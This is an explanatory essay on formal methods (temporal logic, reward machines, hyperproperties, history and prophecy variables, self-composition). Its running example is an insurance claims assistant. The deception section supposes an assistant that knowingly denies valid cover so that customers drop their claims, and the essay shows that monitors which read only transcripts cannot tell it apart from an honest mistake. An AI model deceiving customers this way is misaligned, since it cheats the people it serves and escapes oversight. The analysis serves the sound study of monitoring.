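# Reducing non-trace requirements to trace properties by adding predicates to the labels

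## Traces, labels and the requirements they miss

Linear temporal logic (LTL) and reward machines are two formal languages for stating what an automated agent should do over time. Engineers have long used LTL to verify software and hardware, for example to prove that a program never reaches a forbidden state. Reward machines are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error from numerical rewards. Both languages use a simplified record of the agent's behavior. At each step, a separate component lists which of a fixed set of yes-or-no statements are true, and the formula or machine takes only these lists as input.

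The arrangement works well for requirements about order and repetition. It works badly for requirements that depend on facts outside the run: what the system would have done with other inputs, what would have happened without it, or what the agent was trying to achieve. One option is to keep the temporal language simple and add statements such as "caused harm" or "deceived the user" to the list. Whether this solves the problem or only shifts it to the component that produces the list depends on how well that component can judge such statements.

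### Traces and labels

A trace is the sequence of states and actions in one run of a system, or the sequence of its inputs and outputs if its internal workings can't be observed. For example, an insurer might use a claims assistant, a chatbot built on a language model, to answer customers and work on their cases. A one-day trace of the assistant would include every message it receives, document it opens, reply it sends and change it makes to a case.

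An atomic proposition is a basic yes-or-no statement, such as "the case is closed", from which temporal formulas are built. A labeling function, or labeler, decides which atomic propositions hold at each step. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use what has become the usual signature:

L: S × A × S → 2^AP

S is the set of states, A the set of actions and AP the set of atomic propositions; 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. The labeler takes the state before a step, the action, and the state after it, and returns the set of propositions that are true. Applying it to each step in turn converts the trace into a label trace, such as {complaint}, {}, {answered}, {closed}. Much of the literature also calls the label trace a "trace", but the two need separate names because different runs often have the same label trace and, with some labelers, the same run can receive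 different labels in different systems.

For a chatbot, a single step is often too little to go on. The message "yes, that one too" is a complaint in some conversations and not in others. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, therefore let the labeler read the whole exchange so far:

L: (I × O)^+ → 2^P

I is the set of inputs, O is the set of outputs, P is the set of propositions, and the plus sign marks non-empty finite sequences. History variables in program verification play a similar role by recording the past inside the state. With either signature, the labels must keep enough of the history to settle the question at hand. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) states this condition explicitly for rewards. If the labels don't record who sent a complaint, no formula over them can treat customers' complaints differently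 from brokers' complaints.

### Formulas and machines that read labels

The insurer wants four things from its assistant:

- (a) every complaint is answered before the case closes;
- (b) no customer ends up worse off than if the assistant had done nothing;
- (c) no customer is deceived;
- (d) one customer's private data never affects what another customer is told.

LTL can express (a). Its main operators are G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). Finkbeiner (2021), in *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives the standard semantics: φ U ψ holds at step i if ψ holds at some step k ≥ i and φ holds at every step from i up to, but not including, k. F ψ is then "true U ψ", and G φ means that φ never fails from the current step on. For a single case with at most one open complaint, requirement (a) becomes

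G(complaint → (¬closed U answered)).

The formula "whenever a complaint arrives, the case stays open until an answer arrives" lets the assistant answer and close the case in the same step. It also requires an answer to arrive eventually, so leaving a case open forever without answering the complaint is a violation. The weaker operator W ("weak until") would allow this. If two complaints are open, one answer would satisfy the formula for both, unless the labeler has a separate proposition for each complaint.

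LTL formulas apply to infinite sequences, but a log is finite, so Alamdari and colleagues use three verdicts. A monitor reports "violated" once every possible continuation breaks the formula, "satisfied" once every continuation fulfils it, and "undecided" otherwise. For example, it reports "violated" as soon as the assistant closes a case with a complaint unanswered, but it can't report "satisfied" while another complaint could still arrive.

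A reward machine is a finite-state machine with a start state. At each step it reads the current label set, moves to a next state and outputs a reward. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office. Arriving at the office earns a reward only if the machine is already in its "has coffee" state. A machine for (a) needs states for "nothing outstanding", "complaint open" and "failed". If the case closes too early, the machine moves into "failed" and outputs a penalty.

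The machine has finite memory, so it cannot keep an unbounded count. It also cannot detect a complaint that stays open forever, because no finite sequence of labels reveals that failure. For that reason, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) ranks reward machines below LTL in expressive power. The ranking depends on the measure, though. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 formalisms by the orderings each can produce over policies, which are an agent's rules for choosing actions. By that measure, LTL and reward machines can each express a task that the other cannot.

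### Requirements that no single run can settle

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines the terms that separate (a) from the other three requirements. It models a system as the set T of its traces. A trace property is a set P of traces, and the system satisfies it when T ⊆ P, so each run passes or fails on its own. A hyperproperty is a set H of sets of traces, and the system satisfies it when T ∈ H. "The mean response time in each run is under one second" is a trace property, but "the mean response time over all runs is under one second" is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

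*Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) notes that every property LTL can express is a trace property. LTL therefore cannot express a requirement that is not a trace property. A simple way to show that a requirement is not a trace property is to find a system that breaks it, although each of the system's traces also occurs in some system that meets it. If the requirement were a trace property P, every trace of a compliant system would be in P. All the traces of the offending system would then be in P too, so that system would meet the requirement, which is a contradiction.

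A requirement can still be a trace property even if a system that meets it shares a trace with a system that violates it, unless that trace is the violating system's only one. For example, a careful assistant that answers every complaint and a careless one that ignores some share many traces in which no complaint arrives, yet answering every complaint is a trace property.

**Private data.** Suppose that one customer's file records whether he has a chronic illness. A second customer asks a routine question, to which the assistant can reply in wording A or wording B, both accurate. Consider four assistants:

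| Assistant | Reply if the first customer is ill | Reply if he is healthy | Meets (d)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | yes |
| Always B | B | B | yes |
| Leaky | A | B | no |
| Leaky, reversed | B | A | no |

The leaky assistant has two traces, "ill, A" and "healthy, B". The first also occurs in the assistant that always replies A, and the second in the one that always replies B. The leak lies in how the two traces relate, since neither is wrong by itself.

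Clarkson and Schneider give a version with a single compliant system. The system may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs don't depend on the secret. If it is restricted to always output the secret bit, it leaks the secret, even though the restriction adds no traces. The restriction breaks (d), so (d) can't be a trace property, because removing behaviors from a system never breaks a trace property.

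HyperLTL, an extension of LTL that can quantify over traces, can express (d) directly. Finkbeiner's formula for noninterference requires any two runs with the same inputs apart from the secret to have the same public output. This strict requirement also rules out an assistant that picks its wording by tossing a coin, since two runs with identical inputs may then differ. A looser variant, generalized noninterference, requires only that for any two runs there is a third with the secret of one and the output of the other. The coin-tossing assistant satisfies this variant, while both leaky assistants violate it.

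Probabilities do not rescue the trace-based approach. When LTL serves as an objective for training, Subramani and colleagues score a policy π by J(π) = E[φ(ξ)], the probability that a run ξ of the policy satisfies the formula φ. Whatever the chance that the first customer is ill, the two constant assistants between them produce exactly the same mix of traces as the two leaky ones. Their scores therefore have the same sum:

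J(always A) + J(always B) = J(leaky) + J(leaky, reversed)

The two compliant assistants therefore cannot both outscore the two leaky ones. The same holds for any objective that averages a number assigned to each run. This limit does not apply to an arbitrary function from policies to numbers, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms in their comparison are intractable to optimize in general.

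**Harm.** Two offices use the same assistant. In each, a customer has a claim, the assistant advises her to accept €800, and she accepts. Without the assistant, the staff would have paid her €600 in the first office and €1,000 in the second. The assistant gives this advice every time, so neither office ever produces a run in which it does nothing. Both offices have the same single trace, but (b) holds in the first and fails in the second.

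This is a worse failure than the one over private data. The two offices have identical sets of traces, so (b) is not even a hyperproperty of the assistant's own runs. The offices differ in how the environment would respond to an action that the assistant never takes. Clarkson and Schneider note that a requirement on several systems can become a hyperproperty of one combined system, where each trace joins a run from every system. That would work here if the combined system paired the assistant with a do-nothing policy, but somebody would have to supply the do-nothing runs because the log doesn't contain them.

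**Deception.** For (c), we can compare two versions of the assistant that differ internally. A customer asks whether a badly drafted clause covers a burst pipe. It does, but both versions reply that it does not. The first has misinterpreted the clause and reports its interpretation. The second has interpreted the clause correctly but denies cover because customers who hear "no" tend to drop their claims. If this is the only question either version receives, their inputs and outputs are identical. On any account of deception that requires intent, only the second version deceives.

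The two versions differ, but these traces don't show the difference. If someone redrafted the clause so that nobody could misread it, the first version would answer yes and the second would still answer no. Evidence of this sort comes from inputs that the deployed assistant never received, or from its internal workings. If the trace included the assistant's internal interpretation of the clause, a suitable definition might well make (c) a trace property.

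### Adding the missing propositions

Enrichment means adding propositions to the labels so that a requirement becomes a formula over single label traces. With a proposition "deceived" available, an insurer could demand

G(deceived → F corrected).

Whenever the assistant deceives a customer, a correction follows in the same step or later. This is weaker than (c), which would be G ¬deceived. The other two requirements have equally short formulas, G ¬worse_off and G ¬leaked. A standard LTL monitor can check all of them, and the difficulty is now entirely in deciding when the labeler should output "deceived", "worse_off" or "leaked".

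The theory of hyperproperties offers a precedent. Some logics have a knowledge operator, which states that an agent knows φ, meaning that φ holds on every trace the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. Finkbeiner describes how to eliminate the operator by replacing it with a fresh proposition u and adding a condition that u is true only where the agent knows φ. The original formula then treats u like any other proposition. The added condition still quantifies over other traces, so the translation only moves the comparison between traces into that condition.

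There is a practical case for dividing the work this way. Alamdari and colleagues had language models audit the logs of other language-model agents for breaches of temporal rules in simulated delivery, cooking and science tasks. Small models that only labeled events, with an LTL monitor to track their order, matched or beat frontier models that judged the logs by themselves. This is decent evidence for leaving temporal order to the logic, but it hardly shows that a model can label deception, which is much less visible than a package delivery.

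### Three kinds of labeler

What a labeler takes as input limits what its labels can mean.

A **trace labeler** bases its output only on the trace so far. Both signatures above describe trace labelers, and a trace labeler is enough for "closed" and "answered". The shared-trace argument applies again to the other requirements, because the same trace produces the same labels, and the same labels produce the same verdict. No trace labeler, however sophisticated, can therefore set "worse_off" correctly in both offices, or "deceived" correctly for both versions of the assistant.

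A **system-dependent labeler** also uses the policy or a model of the environment. In the two offices, it could simulate what the staff would have paid without the assistant, compare the sums, and attach different labels to the same trace. Stucki and colleagues make a similar distinction between black-box monitors, which have only the runs they have observed, and gray-box monitors, which also have a model of the runs the system can produce. They prove that no finite collection of observed runs can confirm or refute a requirement that every run have a different partner run that agrees with it on when a certain event occurs, because a missing partner may still appear and a new run may lack one. A gray-box monitor can sometimes decide whether such a requirement holds, but it may have to return no verdict where the analysis of the system is too imprecise. One objection to giving a labeler extra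 access is that it could make the reduction trivial, since a labeler that may use any information could output "requirement met" and the formula would only repeat that label.

A **learned labeler**, or detector, is trained on examples. It typically reads the trace so far, and sometimes also the agent's internal activations. It has no defining formula and may be wrong. Alamdari and colleagues allow classifiers, reward models and prompted language models as labelers, but their proof that the monitor's verdicts are sound assumes a perfect labeler. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Its agent has no access to the true labeling function and has to rely on a fallible model that reads its history of observations and actions. In the running example, a mining robot cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, and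 at one cell that contains only pyrite it assigns a probability of 0.6 to gold. If the labeler reports gold whenever the probability is at least one half, the robot's estimate of the reward machine's state advances as though it had found gold. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) assumes even less, since an algorithm has to infer both the reward machine and the labeling function.

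The restriction on trace labelers also applies to trained ones. A detector that reads only transcripts receives the same text from the mistaken assistant and the deceiving one, so it has to give both the same label or probability. At best it learns how often a reply like this one came from a deceiver in its training examples. That frequency may be useful for deciding which conversations a human should check. But if the detector's output is used as the value of "deceived" in a formula that is supposed to hold of every run, it will be wrong about one of the two assistants.

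## Auxiliary variables that record the past or predict the future

Some of the missing propositions depend only on the run itself. Whether a harm has gone unreported for too long depends on earlier steps, and whether a promise turns out to be empty depends on later ones. Program verification handles such facts with auxiliary variables, which are extra pieces of state that an engineer adds to the description of a system to help with a proof. The system itself never has to store them. History variables, which record what has happened, have been in use since at least the 1970s. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) introduced prophecy variables, which predict what will happen.

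### Adding a history variable

Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, give an exact rule for TLA+, a formal language for specifying systems. A TLA+ specification has an initial condition, Init, and a list of actions that the system can take. Each action is a condition on two successive states, in which x stands for a variable's value before the step and x′ for its value after it. To add a history variable h, the engineer makes two changes:

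- Init becomes Init ∧ (h = f), where f is an expression over the system's own variables;
- each action A becomes A ∧ (h′ = F), where F may use the system's variables before and after the step and the old value of h.

Each action can have its own F. If we hide h, meaning we ignore its values, the new specification allows exactly the same behaviors as the original. It adds none because every new action still contains the old one as a condition, and it loses none because F always supplies a value for h and so never blocks a step.

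An engineer who also added the condition h < 3 to the action "a complaint arrives" would break the rule. If h counts complaints, the description would then allow only three, although more can arrive in reality, and any proof would cover only the cases with at most three complaints.

The example in Lamport and Merz is a server that receives integers and reports whether the latest is the highest so far, the lowest, both or neither. One specification stores every integer received, and another stores only the smallest and the largest. They give identical replies, but the smallest and largest integers don't determine the full set of inputs. A history variable that starts as the empty set and gains each new input records that set, and the real server still needs to store only two numbers.

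### A reporting deadline as a counter

Suppose the insurer requires its assistant to report every harm within three steps. If the labeler supplies the propositions "harm" and "reported", and X means "at the next step", the requirement in LTL is

G(harm → (reported ∨ X reported ∨ XX reported ∨ XXX reported)).

One report covers all harms up to that point. A history variable c, which starts at 0, can replace the look ahead. At each step, the first of these rules that applies gives its new value:

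1. If c is 4, it stays at 4.
2. If the labels include "reported", c becomes 0.
3. If c is above 0, it goes up by 1.
4. If the labels include "harm", c becomes 1.
5. Otherwise c stays at 0.

Up to 4, c is the number of steps, counting from the oldest unreported harm, that have passed without a report. In a run of ten steps it might develop as follows:

| Step | Labels | c | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
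| 1 | none | 0 | nothing to report |
| 2 | harm | 1 | report due by step 5 |
| 3 | none | 2 | |
| 4 | harm | 3 | the deadline is still step 5 |
| 5 | reported | 0 | both harms reported in time |
| 6 | harm | 1 | report due by step 9 |
| 7 | none | 2 | |
| 8 | none | 3 | |
| 9 | none | 4 | deadline missed |
| 10 | reported | 4 | too late |

The requirement is now the invariant c ≤ 3, a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach and can be checked from the current state alone. The counter only needs to track the oldest unreported harm because its deadline comes first and one report clears all of them. If each harm needed its own report, the variable would have to record which of the last three steps had a harm that is still unreported. With at most one harm per step, that makes eight combinations, plus a value for failure.

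Engineers usually prove an invariant by induction, showing that it holds at the start and that no step leads from a state where it holds to one where it fails. Here only a step from c = 3 without a report could break the invariant, so it is enough to show that the assistant always reports when c = 3.

Suppose, though, that the assistant needs one step to draft a report and another to send it. The condition c ≤ 3 allows a state in which c is 3 and no draft exists, and the induction fails from that state even if the assistant never reaches it. We can fix this by proving a stronger invariant, which adds "when c = 3, a draft is ready". *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) describes the same difficulty with a program that computes averages, where the proof works only after excluding states that no run reaches.

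A deadline counted in steps may never pass. TLA+ specifications always allow steps in which none of the system's variables change, and the history variable doesn't change in them either, so an assistant that causes harm and then freezes would never advance the counter. If the trace instead has one entry per minute, whether or not anything happened, the deadline applies to a frozen assistant too. To get the same effect in TLA+, the state would need a clock and a condition that the clock keeps ticking.

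### Which requirements become invariants

The counter works because the deadline is a safety property, meaning that any violation occurs within some finite initial segment of the run and no continuation can undo it. Abadi and Lamport prove that a state machine can generate any safety property on visible behavior. The machine in their proof stores the entire run so far in its hidden state.

The same device works as a history variable. The variable h starts as a sequence containing the first state, and every step appends the new state. The invariant is "some continuation of h satisfies the requirement". If a run violates the requirement, the invariant fails at the end of the initial segment that makes the violation unavoidable. The invariant never fails on a run that satisfies the requirement, because the rest of the run is such a continuation.

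Recording the full past takes memory that grows without limit. The argument also requires only that the set of acceptable segments exist, and for some safety properties no program can decide which segments belong to it. In practice, an engineer looks for a small summary of the past that is still sufficient. Five values of c are enough for the deadline. "Answers never outnumber complaints" needs a count with no upper limit, but not the full record.

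Recording the past does not help with a requirement such as "every harm is eventually reported". This is a liveness property, meaning that any finite segment can be continued in a way that satisfies it. Here a report could always come later, so the invariant over h would always be true, and no label computed from a finite segment can show whether an infinite trace satisfies the requirement.

Abadi and Lamport point out that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and the insurer's requirement (a) contains both. The safety part, that no case closes with a complaint unanswered, needs one bit of history. The method cannot handle the liveness part, that every complaint eventually gets an answer, until somebody sets a deadline.

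The state of a reward machine is also a history variable. Let u be the machine's state, u₀ its start state and δ its transition function. The two changes to the specification are then

Init ∧ (u = u₀) and A ∧ (u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′))).

Lamport and Merz allow an update to use all the inputs to the labeler L. Their theorem applies as long as δ gives exactly one next state for each machine state and label set. The deadline counter is a reward machine with five states, and it could output a penalty when it enters state 4.

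With u in the state, a reward that depended on the whole past depends only on the current step, as standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume. In verification, nobody has to build the history variable, but an agent that should act differently at c = 3 than at c = 1 needs access to c, or a memory from which it can work out c. Giving the agent u doesn't change the possible behaviors of its environment, but it enlarges the set of policies the agent can follow.

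### Predicting one event

The assistant sometimes promises a customer that a colleague will call by Friday. The insurer wants the label "empty_promise" on the step in which the assistant makes a promise that nobody keeps. If the assistant writes the message on Monday, the trace doesn't yet show whether the colleague will call. A history variable could flag the failure on Friday, but it couldn't label Monday's step.

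Lamport and Merz handle such cases with a variable p that makes one prediction at a time about the next occurrence of some action A. Π is the set of possible predictions. For each prediction i in Π, the condition Pred(i) describes the A steps that would make i correct. The engineer first checks that every A step that can occur fits at least one prediction:

A ⇒ ∃ i ∈ Π : Pred(i).

Three changes to the specification follow:

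- Init becomes Init ∧ (p ∈ Π), so p can start with any prediction;
- A becomes A ∧ Pred(p) ∧ (p′ ∈ Π), so A can occur only as predicted, and p then takes any new value;
- every other action B becomes B ∧ (p′ = p).

In the callback example, with one promise open at a time, A is the event that resolves the promise, which is either the colleague calling or Friday passing without a call. Π is {kept, broken}. The label "empty_promise" holds at a step where the assistant makes a promise while p = broken.

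Each original run has several copies with different values of p, and the condition Pred(p) stops the copies whose predictions are wrong, so the construction does not need to compute the future. In a copy with p = kept, Friday cannot pass without a call. If nobody calls in the original run, that copy halts and the copy with p = broken continues.

For this to work, every prediction in Π must remain possible each time p gets a new value. If the engineer allowed only "kept", the description would exclude every run with a broken promise, and a proof that the assistant never breaks a promise would succeed for any assistant, however unreliable.

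The copies that halt do no damage, as Lamport and Merz show in their 2020 paper with a system that only adds 1 to x and a variable that may predict an event that can never occur. Once the variable makes that prediction, x stops changing for good, but the original specification already allowed the system to stop at any time. If the engineer adds a condition that x must keep growing, that condition also eliminates the halted copies.

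An assistant with many customers will have several promises open at once, so the variable holds a separate prediction for each, added when the promise is made and erased when it is resolved. Lamport and Merz use this version for a system that selects data items to send and may withdraw some before sending them.

The prophecy variables that Abadi and Lamport defined in 1988 were stricter. They were history variables with time running backwards, and each state of the system was required to have only finitely many predictions. Abadi and Lamport illustrate the need for this requirement with a machine that counts up from zero and may stop at any number or never. Suppose a variable p predicts the number of remaining steps. If the machine can't count past nine, every run has a correct prediction. Without that bound, no number is correct for the run that counts forever, so adding p would exclude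 that run and in effect require the machine to stop.

The newer construction can allow infinitely many predictions, such as one for each integer a system might send next. Each prediction concerns a single future event, and if that event never happens, no prediction about it is wrong. The newer construction is also much easier to use. Lamport and Merz admit that they never got the original prophecy variables to work on a realistic example.

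### Abadi and Lamport's completeness theorem

Auxiliary variables were developed for comparing a detailed description of a system, S1, with a more abstract one, S2. S1 implements S2 if S2 allows every externally visible behavior of S1. The convenient way to prove this is with a refinement mapping, a function that assigns to each state of S1 a state of S2 with the same visible part. It must map initial states to initial states, and each step of S1 to a step of S2 or to no change. It must also map every run of S1 to one that meets S2's further conditions, which are usually about liveness. The engineer can check all but this last condition on single states and steps instead of whole runs.

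Sometimes S1 implements S2 but no refinement mapping exists. S2 may keep information in its state that S1 has discarded, as in the example with the integers. S2 may also make a choice earlier than S1 does. For example, S2 might pick ten numbers and then display them, while S1 picks each number as it displays it, and an observer can't tell the two systems apart. Finally, S2 may take more internal steps than S1.

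Abadi and Lamport prove that these obstacles are removable. If S1 implements S2, one can add a history variable and then a prophecy variable to S1, without changing its visible behavior, so that a refinement mapping to S2 exists. The theorem has three assumptions:

- **S1 is machine closed.** Its liveness condition excludes no finite segment that its state machine can produce.
- **S2 has finite invisible nondeterminism.** Any finite segment of visible behavior is compatible with only finitely many internal histories.
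- **S2 is internally continuous.** If S2 forbids a complete run, one can tell from the run's visible part, which may be infinite, together with some finite portion of the complete run.

The last assumption fails for a hidden bit that is fixed at the start and is true exactly if the run will eventually stop. If the bit is "true" in an endless run, the error cannot be detected from any finite portion of the run, and the visible part is acceptable with the bit set to "false". The assumptions are mild for safety properties, because every safety property has a specification with finite invisible nondeterminism, and specifications of safety properties are always internally continuous.

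In the proof, the history variable stores the whole run of S1 so far and the prophecy variable stores a matching segment of a run of S2. The theorem therefore guarantees that suitable variables exist, but not that they are simpler than the original problem. A later version of the theorem requires a sufficiently expressive language instead of the three assumptions, and its proof puts an entire run into a constant. Lamport and Merz, who sketch that proof, call the result "a state-based veneer over a behavioral proof". Similarly, adding a proposition may not simplify the problem if its definition contains the whole requirement.

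### Prophecy variables in a compiler

Compilers also depend on facts about the future. Suppose a program computes x before a branch, and only one side of the branch uses x. A good compiler moves the computation to that side, so that it doesn't run when the program takes the other side. To do this, the compiler has to determine whether later code will read x.

Rinard (2026), in *Program Analysis with Prophecy and History Variables in the Nexis Compiler*, treats this knowledge as a prophecy variable, which holds, at each point in the program, the set of variables whose values later code may need. A history variable holds the assignments that the compiler has postponed up to that point and could postpone further. Rinard uses both variables to prove that the transformation is correct and optimal, and the proof assistant Lean 4 checks the proofs.

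*Dataflow Analysis With Prophecy and History Variables* (Rinard and Gadient, 2020) divides the requirement that auxiliary variables leave a system's behavior unchanged into two conditions. "Preservation" means that the program with the added variables has no new executions. "Progress" means that every step of the original program is still possible with the predictions that the analysis supplies.

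Nexis works backwards through the program's code to compute predictions that are safe for every possible continuation, so it doesn't need to wait for a run to end to find out which prediction was right. "Later code may need x" is therefore a statement about all the runs that could follow, including the actual one. The compiler has the complete program, which makes it a system-dependent labeler and lets it act on the prediction in advance. An insurer can't do this because it has no such description of its customers and staff.

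### Systems that share a trace

Once the engineer has fixed the update rule, the trace determines every value of a history variable. For a prophecy variable, more than one value can be consistent with the trace. If the log ends on Wednesday, both "kept" and "broken" are consistent with it, and a monitor should report "undecided". The trace alone still determines which predictions are consistent, so two systems with the same trace get the same history labels and the same set of possible prophecy labels.

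The limit on trace labelers thus extends to both kinds of variable. Neither can separate the two offices in which a customer accepts €800, or the mistaken assistant from the deceiving one, and neither can reveal from a single run that an assistant leaks private data. (Verifiers of hyperproperties do use prophecy variables, but there the predictions concern several runs at once.)

An engineer could get around this by writing into each office's update rule what the staff there would have paid without the assistant, since Lamport and Merz allow constants in the rule. A history variable would then set "worse_off" correctly in both offices. But the two offices would no longer have the same rule, and the engineer would have had to find out both amounts beforehand.

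### Labels that arrive after the action

A proof considers all copies of a run together, with all their predictions, so it does not depend on identifying the right prediction. An assistant in operation has only one run and cannot look up p. Lamport and Merz warn against reading a specification with a prophecy variable as instructions for generating behavior. Such a specification is a test that a finished run passes or fails. Rinard makes the same point about programs, which have no access to their future until they have executed it.

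So a prophecy label can serve only for labeling after the fact. An auditor who reads the log on Saturday can mark Monday's message as an empty promise. A training process can use the label too, if it computes rewards at the end of an episode. The penalty then falls on the step in which the assistant made the promise, and not on a Friday when it may have done nothing at all. In LTL the label is merely a convenience, since the formula

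promise ∧ (¬called U deadline_passed)

picks out the same steps in a completed run.

Stopping the assistant before it sends the message requires a forecast on Monday of whether the call will happen. A cautious analysis in the style of Nexis would flag every promise that might fail, which is probably all of them when colleagues are busy. A learned predictor could estimate the chance of a call and let the likelier promises through, but it will sometimes be wrong. Prophecy variables are sound in a proof because when a wrong prediction stops one copy of a run, another copy carries on. The insurer's office has only one run and so lacks this safeguard, which means a wrong prediction can leave the customer waiting for a call that never comes.

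## Combining several runs into one trace

A leak of private data shows up only when two runs are compared. Self-composition runs k copies of a system in step and treats them as one larger system, whose state at each moment is a tuple with one state per copy. A single trace of the larger system contains k runs of the original. In *A temporal logic of security*, Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013) call this way of combining runs "zip". For example, zipping the sequences 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 gives (1, 4), (2, 5), (3, 6).

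Each proposition gets an index showing which copy it belongs to, so "ill" becomes ill₁ and ill₂, and an ordinary LTL formula can compare the two. Finkbeiner notes that verifiers checked noninterference this way before logics designed for hyperproperties existed.

### Two copies of the leaky assistant

Suppose the leaky assistant opens the first customer's file at step 1, receives the second customer's question at step 2 and replies at step 3, with A for "ill" and B for "healthy". Over two copies, requirement (d) becomes

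G(question₁ ↔ question₂) → G((A₁ ↔ A₂) ∧ (B₁ ↔ B₂)).

If both copies receive the same questions at the same steps, they must give the same replies at the same steps. The assistant has two runs, so the composition has four traces:

| File in copy 1 | File in copy 2 | Replies | Formula holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ill | ill | A, A | yes |
| ill | healthy | A, B | no |
| healthy | ill | B, A | no |
| healthy | healthy | B, B | yes |

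The "ill, healthy" row is the label trace {ill₁}, {question₁, question₂}, {A₁, B₂}. This one trace violates the formula, so a model checker, a program that searches all behaviors of a finite system for a violation, would return it as a counterexample.

The formula holds for a pair of runs that leaks at step 3 if the questions differ at step 5, because its left-hand condition is then false. This doesn't matter if the assistant accepts any question at any time, since some other pair leaks at step 3, receives identical questions afterwards, and so violates the formula. A monitor that has only one pair needs a stricter version. It can use a history variable "same", which stays true until the questions differ, and set the label "leaked" when "same" is true and the replies differ. Requirement (d) is then G ¬leaked, the short formula that a labeler of single runs could not support.

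The labeler now reads only a trace, but someone has to produce that trace by running the assistant twice with different files. Two runs can be enough to prove a leak, but ruling one out requires checking all pairs of runs. The two runs also have to stay synchronized. If the assistant takes one step longer to read an ill customer's file, the replies are identical but arrive at different times, and the formula counts this as a leak. This is a false alarm unless the second customer can measure the delay.

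### Requirements that k runs can refute

Self-composition works for requirements that a fixed number of runs can refute. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2012), in *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties*, use Clarkson and Schneider's definition of a k-safety hyperproperty. A requirement is k-safety if every system that violates it can produce a set of at most k finite run segments such that any system able to produce them all also violates it. Ordinary safety properties are the case k = 1, and noninterference requires k = 2. Composing k copies of the system reduces a k-safety hyperproperty to an ordinary safety property.

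The reduction also works for infinite runs. If every quantifier in a HyperLTL formula is "for all", a model checker can check the LTL formula that follows the quantifiers directly on the composition, even if it contains liveness conditions.

The method also works for requirements that a fixed number of runs can confirm. Suppose the insurer wants to show that its assistant doesn't give every customer the same answer, so it requires the assistant to approve some claim and refuse another. Two copies suffice here as well, but the model checker now looks for a trace in which copy 1 approves and copy 2 refuses, and finding one confirms that the requirement holds. Yasuoka and Terauchi call such requirements k-observable.

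A requirement on the mean response time over all runs fits neither pattern, because further runs can always move the mean up or down. Another difficult case is the requirement that every run answer its complaint by some common deadline. Finkbeiner points out that HyperLTL can't express this, but a logic that also quantifies over propositions can, by introducing a proposition that marks the deadline. If the insurer specifies a particular deadline, the requirement is an ordinary trace property.

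### How many copies a leak of q bits needs

Strict noninterference forbids any leak, which is often too demanding. For example, a login page that answers "match" or "no match" reveals something about the password with every attempt. One may therefore prefer to limit the leak to q bits.

One measure of a leak, the min-entropy measure, is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which seeing the output raises an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. With four equally likely passwords, the login attempt raises this chance from 1/4 to 1/2, because a match reveals the password and a mismatch leaves three candidates. The chance doubles, so the leak is 1 bit. A program that prints the password leaks 2 bits.

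For a deterministic program with equally likely secrets, this measure equals the logarithm of the number of different outputs. The program leaks at most q bits if and only if it has at most 2^q different outputs, so refuting the bound takes ⌊2^q⌋ + 1 runs whose outputs all differ. Yasuoka and Terauchi give the corresponding program, which runs n = ⌊2^q⌋ + 1 copies on separate inputs and asserts that at least two of the outputs are equal.

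For q = 0 this is the two-copy check for noninterference. For q = 1 it takes three copies, and for q = 10 it takes 1,025. Even if each copy had only two states, the composition would have 2^1025 states, a 309-digit number. Verification tools don't list states one by one, but exponential growth in the number of copies is still a serious obstacle to checking a conversation. Ten replies with two possible wordings each have 1,024 combinations, so the 10-bit bound holds trivially, but checking a 9-bit bound takes 513 copies.

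Shannon entropy, the more popular measure, is even harder to check. Yasuoka and Terauchi prove that no fixed number of copies can check an upper bound on the Shannon leak. With four passwords, the login page has a Shannon leak of about 0.81 bits, but with 1,024 passwords it is only about 0.011 bits, because a match is so rare. The min-entropy leak is 1 bit in both cases. An auditor who has seen one "match" and one "no match" can't tell these cases apart, and more passwords that produce "no match" could always lower the Shannon leak further. The min-entropy leak under equally likely secrets is also the largest Shannon leak under any distribution of secrets, so proving a min-entropy bound of q bits proves the Shannon bound too. This is only a partial remedy, because a program may fail the min-entropy check and still have a small Shannon leak.

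### "For every run there is another run"

The method has a problem with generalized noninterference, the looser version of (d), which requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret of one and the output of the other. An LTL formula over three copies must hold on every trace of the composition, including those in which the third copy lacks that secret or output. The formula would therefore require every run to be a suitable third run, when one is enough.

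Koleini and colleagues doubted that self-composition could express such mixtures of "for all" and "there exists" over infinite runs. Their own model-checking algorithm and Finkbeiner's more general one both handle a single switch between the two quantifiers, but an exact check must complement an automaton, which can make it exponentially larger. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022), in *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification*, consider this infeasible for larger systems and study a less computationally demanding method that treats the requirement as a game. An opponent builds the "for all" runs step by step, and a player answers each step by extending the "there exists" run in a separate copy. If the player has a winning strategy, the requirement holds. A computer can solve the game in polynomial time, but the player sometimes loses even though the requirement holds, because the right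 move depends on what the opponent will do later.

One of their example programs, adapted here to the insurer, has this problem. An assistant tosses a coin and, in the next step, opens the first customer's file and replies to the second customer. On heads, it replies A if the first customer is ill and B if he is healthy. On tails, it does the opposite. All four combinations of file and reply are possible, so generalized noninterference holds, and with a fair coin the reply reveals nothing to anyone who can't see the toss. But in the game, the player has to choose the result of the third run's coin toss before the opponent has fixed the file in the first run and the reply in the second. If the player picks heads, the opponent can choose "ill" and B, which heads can't produce.

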